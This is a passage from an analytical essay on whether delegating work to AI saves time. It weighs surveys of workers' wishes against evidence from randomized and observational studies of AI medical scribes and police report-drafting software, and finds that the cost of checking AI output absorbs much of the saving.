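These developers also wanted to spend more time on documentation than they did. They seem to have wanted good documentation to exist, whoever wrote it. One said the company didn't reward this work, so people wrote and updated documentation as volunteers. A wish to automate a task can therefore mean that the task gets too little attention, and in such cases AI could add a lot of value without saving anyone much time.

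People can find a task tiring and still not want a machine to do it, so researchers can easily misread such data. Kumar and colleagues noticed that developers who felt productive but dissatisfied spent a lot of time mentoring, and concluded that mentoring was an ideal candidate for automation. But their respondents wanted more time for mentoring in an ideal week, and only seven written answers asked for help with onboarding new colleagues. A year later, developers told Choudhuri and colleagues clearly that they wanted to keep mentoring human.

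Both surveys come from a single large employer that sells AI coding tools. Only 8% of the developers Kumar and colleagues invited completed their survey, which ran during a companywide push on security that may have changed how developers spent their working week. Choudhuri and colleagues got responses from 15% of those they invited and excluded the few who had never used AI.

### Distrust and attachment

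People who don't want to hand a task to AI may distrust the AI or be attached to the task. Better systems should overcome distrust, but they could make people who are attached to their tasks more reluctant, because they threaten more of the work those people enjoy.

In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analyze what the same 860 developers wrote about the AI systems they wanted, and emphasize the developers' attachment to their work. The researchers identified 22 systems that developers wanted, including one that would keep documentation up to date with code changes and another that would sort customer support requests. They use the term "bounded delegation" for the common pattern, in which developers wanted AI to do the assembly work around their craft but not the craft itself. Some developers wanted to keep even tasks they thought AI could plausibly do, so the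 researchers doubt that better models will move this boundary much.

Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI, including 125 scientists. The scientists mainly used AI to review literature, write manuscripts and fix code, not to generate hypotheses or for experiments. Yet 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, and a common wish was for AI that could produce new scientific ideas. Trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of their interviews. A mathematician complained that checking AI's output took as long as doing the work by hand. These scientists would have delegated some of their most expert work if they had trusted the results, and AI has since become much better at such work.

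In the general workforce, people more often wanted to keep the tasks that defined their professional identity and delegate routine ones. A pastor hoped AI would save enough time on administration "to be with the people". Some educators and others who were anxious about AI set firm limits, such as always writing their own lesson plans. Yet 48% of the interviewees had considered moving toward jobs managing and overseeing AI systems instead of doing the technical work themselves. Evidently, many people who want to keep their core tasks don't expect to, or would accept a different job if the alternative looked worse.

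Distrust seems to explain more of professionals' reluctance to hand work to AI than attachment to the work does. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more desire for automation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling went with 0.08 points less desire. Among the WORKBank workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI, 45.0% mentioned doubts about its accuracy or ability and 16.3% mentioned its lack of human qualities. The identity effect among Microsoft developers was small. Some of the link with trust may run the other way, since people who like the idea of automation may talk themselves into trusting it. Still, the boundary will probably move further than Choudhuri and colleagues expect.

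The line between core and peripheral tasks won't move equally for everyone. Physicians already disagree about whether diagnosis or personal care is the part of their work to protect, and someone who writes because they love writing has no reason to stop when AI gets good at it.

### Wishes and behavior

Anthropic could compare what its interviewees described with how people actually used Claude. Of the interviewees, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. In the company's latest analysis of Claude conversations at the time, augmentation made up 47% and automation 49%, with the rest unclassified. The company offered several possible explanations:

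- The interviewees may differ from the Claude users in the earlier analysis.
- People may revise Claude's output after the chat ends, so that a conversation looks more automated than the work really was.
- They may use other companies' AI for different tasks.
- What they report may differ from what they do.
- They may experience their use of AI as more collaborative than it is.

The two figures also count different things, since the first is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations. Someone who spends an hour a day working through problems with Claude, and also has it translate 20 short documents, could truthfully call AI a collaborator even though most of their conversations would count as automation.

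The gap between reported and observed augmentation is 13 percentage points instead of 18 when measured with usage data from November 2025, a month before Anthropic published the interviews. Anthropic (2026) put augmentation at 52% and automation at 45% that November. Augmentation rose slightly again in February, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026). People probably do overstate how much they collaborate with AI, but by less than the original comparison suggested.

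How much people delegate also depends heavily on the product. Anthropic's programming interface lets companies build Claude into their own software, and in a September 2025 report the company classified 77% of business use through it as automation. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) compares its chat products with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works more independently. When people produced a blog post or article, the median chat conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so differences in the work itself are unlikely to explain the gap. When delegating is convenient, people may hand over work that they would have said in a survey they wanted to keep.

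All 125 creative professionals wanted to remain in control of their work, but many acknowledged moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control. Both had asked for help, received something usable and kept it, without deliberately deciding to delegate the core of the job.

The ten occupations in WORKBank whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in December 2024 and January 2025. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that usage data miss a lot of demand. That seems right, although the share depends on how many people work in those occupations and who had started using Claude by then. Programmers and people in related jobs make up about 4% of US employment but account for roughly 30% of Claude use. Some of the lawyers, accountants and health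 care workers Anthropic interviewed weren't allowed to use AI at work.

Anthropic's interviews have other weaknesses, most of which the company acknowledges. It recruited the 1,250 professionals through crowdwork platforms, where people may be more comfortable with AI than most workers. An AI system conducted the 10-to-15-minute interviews and helped analyze them. People who know they are talking to an AI system about AI may judge it more kindly, or may decline to take part. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since Claude is easier to sell if AI takes the drudgery and leaves people the meaningful work. However, the company published the transcripts, so others can check its interpretation.

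For its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to a sample of their sessions, so the data on attitudes and use came from the same people. The typical respondent still hoped that AI would preserve meaningful work and automate drudgery. But those who used Claude in the most automated way were also the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. Delegating a lot may have shown them that they had little to fear, but it's at least as likely that people with secure jobs and plenty of interesting work feel freer to delegate. The sample also left out infrequent users, who may include many of those who tried delegating and disliked it.

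Nearly all of these studies concern what workers would choose. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that once an employer has deployed an AI system, workers have to operate within the authority and accountability it creates. The brand writer's agency made her start from AI text, but her work would look like willing delegation in an AI company's records.

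## How much time delegation saves, worked through on doctors' notes

Whether people delegate a peripheral task to AI by choice or because an employer insists, the time they save depends on how long the task took before, how often they use AI for it, and how much work the AI's output leaves them. Doctors' notes are the best test, because many clinicians now use AI scribes and record systems log how long they spend on notes. On average, scribes seem to save about a tenth of that time, which is worthwhile but much less than many clinicians think they save.

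### The arithmetic

Suppose a doctor works ten hours to see 20 patients, and spends two of those hours writing notes. She uses an AI scribe for half of her visits, and it cuts the time she spends on those notes by 40%. She saves 24 minutes, so the same 20 patients now take 9.6 hours. If she uses the 24 minutes to see more patients, she can see 20.8 in ten hours, or about 4% more.

In general, let *s* be the share of working time that a task takes, *a* the share of cases in which the person uses the tool, and *r* the fraction by which the tool cuts net time per case. The old workload now takes 1 − *s·a·r* of the old time. In the same hours as before, output can therefore rise by at most a factor of

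1 / (1 − *s·a·r*)

In the example, *s* is 0.2, *a* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.4, which gives 1/0.96. This is an upper limit because it assumes that all the saved time goes into more of the same work and that the rest of the job takes as long as before. But visits may get slightly longer if the doctor has to describe her examination aloud for the scribe.

A tool saves the most time when it handles every case and takes none of the person's time. Then *a* and *r* both equal 1, and the factor becomes 1/(1 − *s*). Computer engineers know this result as Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

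| Share of working time the task takes | Gain if AI saves 30% of the time in half of cases | Ceiling if the task vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 100% |
| 75% | 12.7% | 300% |

If a task fills a tenth of the day, delegating it to even a perfect tool can raise output by at most 11%. This limit depends only on the task's share of the day, not on whether the task is core or peripheral.

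The hardest number to pin down is *r*, because the person still has some work to do on each case:

*r* = 1 − (instructing + checking + repairing) / time by hand

Instructing a scribe mostly means asking the patient for permission and starting the recording. Checking means reading, correcting and approving the draft. Repairing means dealing with mistakes that got past the check, for instance when a pharmacist phones about a wrong dose.

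Suppose a note takes five minutes by hand. With a scribe, the doctor spends half a minute giving instructions, two and a half minutes checking the draft and, averaged over many notes, half a minute repairing mistakes. The total is three and a half minutes, so *r* is 30%. After a complicated visit she might need four minutes to check the draft, and then she saves nothing. The speed of drafting matters only if she has to wait for it. She could skip the checking, but more mistakes would get through and somebody would have to repair them later.

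### Checking cost

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work moves from writing to checking. The researchers filmed nine primary care physicians in Ontario as they saw people playing patients, twice with an AI scribe and twice without. The scribe cut the doctors' typing and writing time by 69%, from 329 seconds to 100. But the time between the end of the conversation and the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209, probably because the doctors were reading and editing the draft. The whole encounter took 861 seconds with the scribe and 923 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

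The 69% is a fair measure of typing but a very poor measure of net time saved. A real clinic might do somewhat better than the simulation, where the scribes weren't connected to the record system and the doctors had to copy the notes into it. The simulation also had only nine doctors, so the increase in work after the conversation could be due to chance.

Checking doesn't seem to get much quicker with practice. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, studied a scribe at a large Swedish health care provider. The median editing time was 93 seconds per note, and it did not fall significantly as clinicians kept using the tool. Clinicians who had fully adopted the scribe estimated that a note used to take them 6.7 minutes and now took 4.7. Editing alone would take nearly a quarter of the old time.

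The 93 seconds run from the first edit to the last, so they include interruptions and leave out any reading before the first edit. Sanmark and colleagues had to exclude 138,196 notes with no recorded editing. Clinicians may have accepted those notes unchanged, finished them in the record system or thrown them away, and these possibilities have very different implications for how long checking takes. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the scribe, although the one who ran the statistics does not.

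Direct observation avoids most of these problems. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers sat in on 169 consultations at a Singapore hospital and timed everything the clinician did at the computer, including waiting for the draft, editing it and copying it over. With the scribe, documentation time fell 15%, from 5.3 minutes per patient to 4.5. Total time per patient went from 13.7 minutes to 13.2, which was not a significant change. The nine clinicians were experienced users who chose which session to do with the scribe, so 15% may be near the upper end of what this tool could save at the time.

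### The randomized trials

Clinicians who sign up for a scribe may differ from those who don't, so it is best to assign scribes at random. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a UCLA trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe for two months from November 2024. Relative to the control group, time per note fell 9.5% with Nabla (margin of error 1.8% to 17.2%) and 1.7% with DAX (margin of error from a 9.4% decrease to a 5.9% increase). The DAX result was not statistically significant, but the two ranges overlap considerably, so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is the better product.

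UCLA Health's press release, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, gives the Nabla result in seconds. The average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But doctors in the control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the scribe itself accounted for about 23 seconds. A family doctor with 12.8 visits a day, the average in the 349 health systems described earlier, would save about five minutes a day.

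Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If Nabla did not change the time they spent on other notes, it must have cut the time for notes written with it by about a third. This is close to the 30% in the invented example above, and it suggests that the average saving was small largely because physicians used Nabla in so few visits.

*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review, describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time in notes fell from 5.3 minutes per visit to 4.8. Non-users' time in the same setting also fell, from 5.0 minutes to 4.7. Without this control group, the scribe would have appeared to save 30 seconds a visit instead of 12.

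The other randomized trial, at the University of Wisconsin, mainly concerned clinicians' wellbeing. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes how 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to three groups that started using a scribe called Abridge at different times. Clinicians still waiting to start served as the control group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, too little to pass the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they had two main outcomes.

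The Wisconsin clinicians also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes. Their work outside office hours appeared to fall by 30 minutes a day, but when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and was no longer statistically significant. The saving on notes held up under a similar check.

The savings were probably larger than at UCLA because the clinicians used the scribe more. Afshar and Baumann put median use at 71%. Over the full 24 weeks, the scribe produced only 38% of notes, but that figure presumably includes periods before some clinicians had access to the scribe. The trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the technology and had at least 20 patient visits a week.

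The Wisconsin health system also saved money by using fewer virtual scribes, people who write clinicians' notes remotely. After the AI rollout, the number of clinicians with virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35 and costs fell by $4.4 million. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a human scribe program at two academic emergency departments that cut documentation time by 36%. For clinicians who already delegated their notes to a person, the main advantage of AI may therefore be its lower price.

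### Five institutions and the formula

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026) is the largest controlled comparison. It compared changes over time among 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe and 6,772 who did not, at five US academic institutions. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the record overall, and had about 0.5 more visits a week. The time they spent in the record outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

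The minutes saved are per eight hours of scheduled appointments, not per working day. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from one of the five institutions, calls them daily reductions, which would be right only for someone with eight hours of appointments every day. These clinicians averaged 28.2 visits a week before they got the scribe. If eight scheduled hours hold about 13 visits, they had the equivalent of just over two such days a week and saved about 35 minutes a week on notes.

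Before the scribe, they spent 2.68 hours (161 minutes) on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Sixteen minutes is 10% of that. This figure already combines *a* and *r* because it averages over everyone who received the tool, including people who hardly used it.

Calculating *s* also requires total working time. The clinicians did 3.53 hours of record work outside their eight scheduled hours, for a total of about 11.5 hours, or 692 minutes. Notes took 23% of this. Multiplying that by 10% gives 2.3%, so output could rise by about 2.4% (1/0.977 ≈ 1.024). For someone with 28.2 visits a week, that is 0.67 more visits. The clinicians actually had 0.49 more, or 1.7%.

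The prediction falls to 0.56 visits if we use the 13 minutes of total record time, which may be the better measure because it accounts for extra work elsewhere in the record. Both predictions are well within the study's margin of error (0.17 to 0.81 visits), so at first sight clinicians used most of the saved time for visits.

The figures for different groups of clinicians make this less convincing. The table below applies the formula to each group's starting point, using the time saved on notes.

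| Clinicians with a scribe | Minutes saved on notes per eight scheduled hours | Extra weekly visits the formula allows | Extra weekly visits observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.0 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Used it in at least half of visits | 27.3 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Primary care | 26.9 | 1.45 | 0.18 |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Primary care clinicians saved more than twice as much time as medical specialists but had hardly any extra visits. Specialists had slightly more extra visits than the formula allows, though the margins of error are wide enough for this to be chance. The close match for the whole sample is therefore partly luck. None of the institutions required clinicians with a scribe to see more patients. Saving 16 minutes over 13 visits also frees only a little over a minute per visit, and it's hard to fit another patient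 into gaps that short.

Clinicians with a scribe had "more" visits only in the sense that their visits fell by less than the comparison group's. Average weekly visits fell during the study from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians with a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. Similarly, about half of the raw difference in documentation time arose because notes began to take the other clinicians longer. These raw averages are rough, since the "after" period started when the first clinician at each institution got a scribe, but a hospital manager who expected an extra half visit on the schedule might well not have seen one.

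The financial gain was also modest. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate extra revenue of $167 per clinician per month at Medicare rates, before subtracting the cost of the scribe. Some of that revenue may have come from more complete notes that let clinicians bill visits at a higher level.

If notes took no time, these clinicians could fit in at most 30% more visits, since 1/(1 − 0.23) ≈ 1.30. The time actually saved allowed for 2.4% more, less than a tenth of that. At the time of the study, scribes were limited mainly by how little clinicians used them and how much work each draft still needed, rather than by the small share of the day that notes take. The data end in August 2025 and AI has improved a lot since, so checking and fixing drafts may already take less time.

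### Errors and low use

Only 32% of the clinicians with a scribe used it in at least half of their visits. This somewhat understates heavy use, because it counts 452 clinicians whose use the researchers couldn't measure as non-heavy users. Among those with known use, the share was 43%. Even by that measure, most clinicians used the scribe in fewer than half of their visits, though they had usually asked for it.

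One reason may be that fast writers have little to gain. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) covers 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who chose to adopt a scribe. For every additional 10% of visits in which they used it, they spent half a minute less on notes per scheduled hour. If this rate held throughout, a doctor who went from never using the scribe to using it in every visit would save 40 minutes per eight scheduled hours. But most of the savings went to physicians who had been slow at notes before.

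Doctors also choose which patients to use an AI scribe for. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 10,344 emergency visits at Stanford, where physicians used a scribe in 18.2% of cases. These patients were younger, less urgently ill and much more likely to be seeing the doctor by video than the rest. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that the scribe saved 73 seconds of documentation per patient during the shift. Total record time fell by only 57 seconds, and documentation after the shift rose by 9 seconds.

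Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that a doctor who used the scribe for all 20 patients in a shift would save about 24 minutes. At the actual usage rate of 18.2%, the doctor would save a little over four minutes. A doctor who switched to using it every time would probably save somewhere between the two, because *a* and *r* are not independent. If doctors already use the scribe where they expect it to work best, each further case will tend to save less.

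Errors give doctors a good reason to be selective. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild patient safety event. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, reviews the few available error analyses and concludes that omissions are frequent and that accuracy falls as visits become more complex. Notes for complex visits take the longest to write by hand, so a tool that handles them badly misses many of the largest potential time savings.

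Omissions also take a lot of effort to check for. The doctor can spot a false statement as she reads the note, but to spot an omission she has to remember the visit well enough to know what the note should contain. Sparing her that effort is a large part of the scribe's appeal.

Most drafts are nevertheless fairly good. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) studied 79 clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii, who rated 494 of their notes. The clinicians gave 87% of the notes one of the top two scores for accuracy and about 5% one of the bottom two. They edited less than a quarter of the text in 84% of notes, and 21% needed no editing. But a clinician has to read each note to know whether it needs editing.

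Comparisons of AI-drafted notes with notes written by people have had mixed results. In Wisconsin, professional coders compared the diagnosis codes used for billing with the contents of the notes, and AI-drafted notes scored 6.9 out of 10, against 5.9 for notes written by clinicians. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) reports on a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* under the headline that humans still write better notes. Both could be true, since a note can support a bill well and still leave out something the next doctor needs.

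### Why the savings feel larger than they are

In the San Francisco study, 86.5% of the 252 physicians who answered a survey said the scribe had reduced the time they spent on documentation. But the time savings physicians perceived had no overall association with the savings measured from the record system's logs. A physician whose logged time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying the scribe had decreased it "significantly", compared with 42.5% for one who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

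The Hawaii study has a similar gap between clinicians' reports and the logs. Before the scribe, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week on notes outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. In the logs, clinicians who used the scribe in most visits cut their total time in notes by 13.6 minutes a day, but their evening and weekend record work fell only from 27 minutes a day to 24, which was not a significant change. The survey included everyone and the logs only these heavy users, who should have saved the most, so the difference in samples makes the gap harder to explain.

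Part of the answer may be that clinicians credit the scribe with savings they would have made anyway. The average Nabla user at UCLA got 41 seconds faster per note, but users can't tell from their own experience that 18 of those seconds would have come without the scribe. This can't explain the physicians whose logged time didn't change.

Doctors may be mistaking less effort for less time. Without a scribe, a doctor has to remember what the patient said until she can write it down, and an unfinished note can stay on her mind for the rest of the afternoon. The San Francisco researchers suggest that relief from this burden could feel like saving time. In Hawaii, clinicians rated the mental demand of writing notes at 12.3 out of 20 before the scribe and 6.6 with it, a much larger drop than in logged time.

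The wording of the surveys also encourages generous answers. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) analyzed surveys from six US health systems, in which clinicians reported spending 0.9 fewer hours a week writing notes after hours, or about 11 minutes per workday. The follow-up questions began with the words "With Abridge", which reminded clinicians which product they were judging. In the *JAMA* study, the logs showed that work outside scheduled hours fell by only three minutes per eight scheduled hours, which could have been chance. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared clinicians in a three-month pilot with similar clinicians outside it, and found a median saving of 2.4 minutes in the record per appointment but no reduction in time after hours.

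The logs are also imperfect. They may understate the scribe's benefit because they omit handwritten reminders and the effort of remembering, both of which a scribe could reduce. They may also omit editing that clinicians do in the scribe company's own software, which would overstate the benefit. Neither error seems large enough to turn a few minutes a day into several hours a week.

Large totals can give the same exaggerated impression of how much time scribes save. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, saved 15,700 hours of documentation in a year. Ekstrom puts that deployment at about 2.5 million visits, which makes the saving about 23 seconds per visit, close to Nabla's at UCLA. Ekstrom also credits Kaiser with saving nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks, but across more than 7,000 physicians that would be about 14 minutes a week each.

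### Why burnout falls more than the minutes explain

In the six health systems that Olson and colleagues studied, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Saving 11 minutes a day probably doesn't explain a drop that large. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the *JAMA* study, says in Mass General Brigham's release that the time savings are unlikely to fully account for the changes in burnout that other studies report. Her study didn't measure burnout, so the time savings and the burnout figures come from different groups of clinicians.

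Weak survey design probably accounts for some of the fall. Olson and colleagues had no control group. Only 60% of participants completed both surveys, and those who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to finish. The scribe's maker sent out the surveys at five of the six health systems, and the answers were not anonymous, so participants who wanted to keep the scribe had a reason to praise it. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant improvement.

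Selection may contribute too. People who volunteer for a scribe are often interested in technology, and some of them probably sign up when their paperwork is at its worst and might feel better a month later even without one. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, combined three studies of burnout among scribe users and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved. But they rate the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because the participants were early adopters who had volunteered. They estimate that a new hospital could see anything from a very large fall in burnout to a large rise.

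But selection can't explain the difference between groups in a randomized trial, and both randomized trials found improvements. The UCLA results are especially informative because the researchers measured time and wellbeing in the same people. Physicians with DAX saved no significant time on notes, yet their work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4 relative to the control group. With Nabla, which did save time, it fell by 0.23. If saving time were the main cause, exhaustion should have fallen clearly more with Nabla.

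Lower mental load is the most likely explanation. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, the DAX group improved by 40 points relative to the control group and the Nabla group by 32, though the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. Gong and colleagues rate the evidence that scribes reduce mental workload as moderate certainty, higher than the evidence on burnout.

Gong and colleagues point out that supervising AI is itself demanding, and none of the studies they reviewed used an established questionnaire to measure the burden of checking its work. In Hawaii, the mental demand of notes fell by almost half, but the number of clinicians reporting burnout fell only from 47 to 40 out of 79, which was not statistically significant. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group of that size, and people burn out for many reasons besides notes.

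Scribes may also let doctors pay more attention to their patients, which is part of why many doctors chose the profession. The observers in Singapore found that clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without it, and 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians said they were more focused on the patient and less stressed. Clinicians in Hawaii also felt more able to give patients their undivided attention, but their patients' ratings barely changed. Among patients of clinicians who used the scribe heavily, the share who said the clinician definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2%, and the high starting score left little room for improvement.

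Even the randomized trials can't rule out wishful thinking, because the clinicians knew whether they had a scribe. A clinician who has waited weeks for a popular new tool may well report feeling better after getting it. If wishful thinking alone explained the benefit, the benefit should fade as the novelty wears off, but Afshar and Baumann found no sign of that during their 24-week trial.

A doctor who saves 23 seconds per note probably benefits less from the extra time than from no longer having to keep the whole visit in her head. The San Francisco researchers warn that hospitals could cancel out the improvement in wellbeing if they respond to the scribe by asking doctors to see more patients. Most of those doctors wouldn't have the spare time to see them.

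## Evidence from police reports, lesson preparation and bookkeeping

Police officers, like doctors, talk to people, look around, and later have to write down what happened. Software can now draft their reports from recordings. AI scribes save doctors about a tenth of their time on notes, but the only randomized trial of report-writing software for police detected no saving. Science teachers in England cut their lesson preparation time by almost a third with ChatGPT, although preparing lessons is much closer to the core of teaching than paperwork is to the core of policing. Whether delegating a task to AI saves time seems to depend less on whether the task is peripheral than on how much work it takes to check the output.

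### The Manchester trial

The best-known AI tool for writing police reports is Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested. The software transcribes the camera's audio and turns the transcript into a narrative, which the officer edits and approves. Fradella and White (2026) report in *AI is writing police reports* that hundreds of American police departments use it.

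Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested Draft One in the patrol division of the Manchester, New Hampshire, police department in spring 2024. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual, and they published their planned analysis beforehand. The department's records system logged when officers opened and submitted each report, so the researchers could time 755 reports.

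In the main analysis, reports took about 30 minutes less in the Draft One group, but the margin of error was too wide to conclude much from this. A few reports had extremely long times, presumably because officers left them open while doing something else. Adams and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the reports with the longest times, and the apparent saving disappeared.

| Reports included | Average without Draft One (minutes) | Difference with Draft One (minutes) | Margin of error (minutes) |
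|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

Another analysis of the trial measured differences in proportion, which reduces the influence of extreme times. In that analysis, Draft One users were 2% faster, with a margin of error from about 20% faster to 20% slower. The trial therefore rules out the time savings of half or more that some departments report, but it could have missed a saving of a tenth, like the one doctors get from scribes. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also showed no significant effect.

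When the study came out, Ian Adams, a former police officer who led the trial, told KQED that it concerned "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), he says flatly that the tool saved no time. The earlier, narrower description is more accurate. The trial also tested a product built on GPT-4, which is now a very old model.

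### How checking used up the saving

The trial timed whole reports, so it didn't measure how long officers spent editing. Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant and co-author of the study, suggests in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that officers spent the time verifying and correcting the drafts, and that they still had to do the data entry the software couldn't handle.

Police reports involve a lot of data entry, because officers typically fill in a separate record for every victim, witness and suspect they spoke to and every item of property they collected. Many also use templates for common offenses, so the easiest narratives were quick to write even before AI.

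Suppose a report takes 50 minutes, 30 for data entry and 20 for the narrative. With Draft One, the officer doesn't type a first draft, but she spends 12 minutes checking the AI's draft against her memory and five minutes adding what the microphone missed. The report now takes 47 minutes, a saving of 6%, which is far too little for the Manchester trial to detect.

Axon says Draft One can deliberately leave gaps for officers to fill, insert errors for them to find, and require them to write a minimum amount themselves. These features discourage officers from approving a draft unread, but they also take time.

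Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion after a free three-month trial of Draft One in 2024. According to Early in *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*, the department had hoped to save significant time but didn't. Deputy Chief Gina Burington said that reviewing the drafts cut into the time officers saved on writing. The drafts also left out anything officers had seen but hadn't said aloud.

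Officers can avoid the second problem by talking more. The Manchester researchers trained them to describe their actions and observations during an incident and to record a spoken summary. Any extra time this took came before the officer opened the report, so the trial didn't count it.

### What vendors and officers believe

When Axon launched Draft One, Police Magazine quoted a much higher figure from a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said his agency had cut the time spent writing reports by 82%. A year later, Axon's *More time for what matters* (2025) put the Fort Collins saving at 67% and listed 61% for the Leon County Sheriff's Office and 50% for police in Campbell, California. Axon also said Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each, and described a survey in which users note whether they saved time.

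These departments may have measured something narrower than Manchester did. In Leon County, reports took 24.6 minutes before Draft One and 9.5 minutes with it, while Manchester reports had historically averaged about 55 minutes. Leon County may have timed only the narrative, but saving 15 minutes on a 55-minute report would still be a 28% reduction, which the Manchester trial should have detected. Adams suspected that the original 82% came from officers' own estimates.

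Such estimates are weak evidence here. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial. Of those who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time, but officers in the control group had about equally favorable views of its speed and usefulness. The users' opinions may therefore reflect their expectations as much as their experience using it.

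Adams says on the podcast that the officers who reported saving time were wrong. Some probably were, but slow writers could have saved time while fast ones lost it, leaving an average saving of zero. Barter's explanation is that the tool leaves officers with less thinking to do, which feels like saving time. That explanation also fits the doctors with scribes.

Most police departments are poorly placed to evaluate AI software themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that roughly three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers. An agency that small has few people who could do the evaluation and too few reports for a good trial, so it will tend to rely on testimonials.

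### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

A pilot in Hertfordshire, England, gave a worse result than Manchester's. Officers there interview some domestic abuse victims by video, and a program called ADA turns the audio into a witness statement and other documents. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, report that ADA drafted a statement in two or three minutes. But for cases that led to an investigation, calls took six minutes longer and administrative work took 48 minutes longer. Across all incidents, ADA added an average of 18.5 minutes each.

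Most officers who had used ADA nevertheless said preparing statements had become faster. The police force supplied the timing data, cases were not randomly assigned, and officers were still helping to develop the software, so the 18.5 minutes may overstate the time a finished product would add. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also think the longer calls could reflect greater care.

Their examples show why checking took so long. A witness statement should be in the witness's own words, but ADA wrote "ceased his attempt" where most people would say "stopped". In the officer's version of one case, a man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand, while in ADA's he took it and ended the call. An early draft for another case described clear weather that nobody had mentioned. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought a diligent officer might want to rework half the text in one of their examples.

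The software also created new paperwork. If a case goes to court, the police have to disclose that the original transcript exists and provide any amended versions. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected at least three additional documents per case. Some interviewees also described a second round of checking later, which wasn't in the official plan.

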